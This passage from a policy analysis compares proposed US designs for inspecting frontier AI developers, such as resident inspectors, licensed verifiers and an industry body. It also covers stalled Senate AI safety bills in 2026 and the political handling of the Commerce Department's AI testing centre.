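| Supervision under a training ban | A government agency | Not settled | Documents, meetings and interviews at any level | The agency |
| Government examiners | The federal government | Dedicated funding, source not settled | Models to test, and evidence of safety practices | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
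| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | The developer hires; the Commerce Department can revoke the licence | The developer | Whatever records, staff and systems are reasonably necessary | A court can enforce the reporting duties |
| Industry body | The body, under its board | Computing providers, through a charge | Records from the whole life of a model, and the model itself | The body before release; the federal supervisor afterwards |

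ARI's examiners look the most promising in theory, because the company neither chooses them nor pays them directly. But they also depend most on the government wanting them to be independent.

### The case against all of them

Industry's stated objections are fairly narrow. ArcaMax reported that NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the June draft but complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets and private records. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour a new body, raise the more serious problems of espionage risk and the lack of settled methods for assessing models.

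Supporters of resident inspectors should worry most about how the government would use them. Thomas describes how the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and how the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Resident inspectors would give such an administration much more information about each company and more ways to reward or punish it.

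This is a good reason to put the grounds for intervention in a statute and let courts review them. It is a weaker argument against having inspectors, since the government stopped Fable 5 without any.

### Stalled in the Senate

Congress has not chosen between these designs, and part of the dispute is over state regulation. The June draft would override state regulation of AI for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft's provisions on safety frameworks would also expire after three years, and developers would have the first year to comply, so the provisions would be in actual operation for about two years.

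In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It too would have overridden state laws. ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking them to require independent audits and leave states free to go further. By September 29, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

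That same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz blocked the request by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A Republican bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, had failed in the same way two weeks earlier, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Because one senator can defeat such a request, neither attempt shows what a majority would support.

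Warner had also introduced a bill in July that would require developers to give the government their models instead of hosting inspectors. They would give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December, which leaves the voluntary White House accord as the main federal arrangement.

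### The testing centre as a trial run

The Commerce Department already has a small group of AI testers, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Several of the proposals would build on it, so its treatment in 2026 is a fair indication of what might happen to federal inspectors.

The centre's director lost the job in April, within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a news report that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and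 the national cyber director. In November, former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but without published reports outsiders would be unable to tell.

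No statute prevented any of this. A law could require the centre to publish its reports, specify who receives them first, and increase its funding, though after *Slaughter* it probably could not protect the person in charge from being fired. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Employing 120 resident inspectors at $1 million each would cost $120 million, twelve times what the centre gets now.
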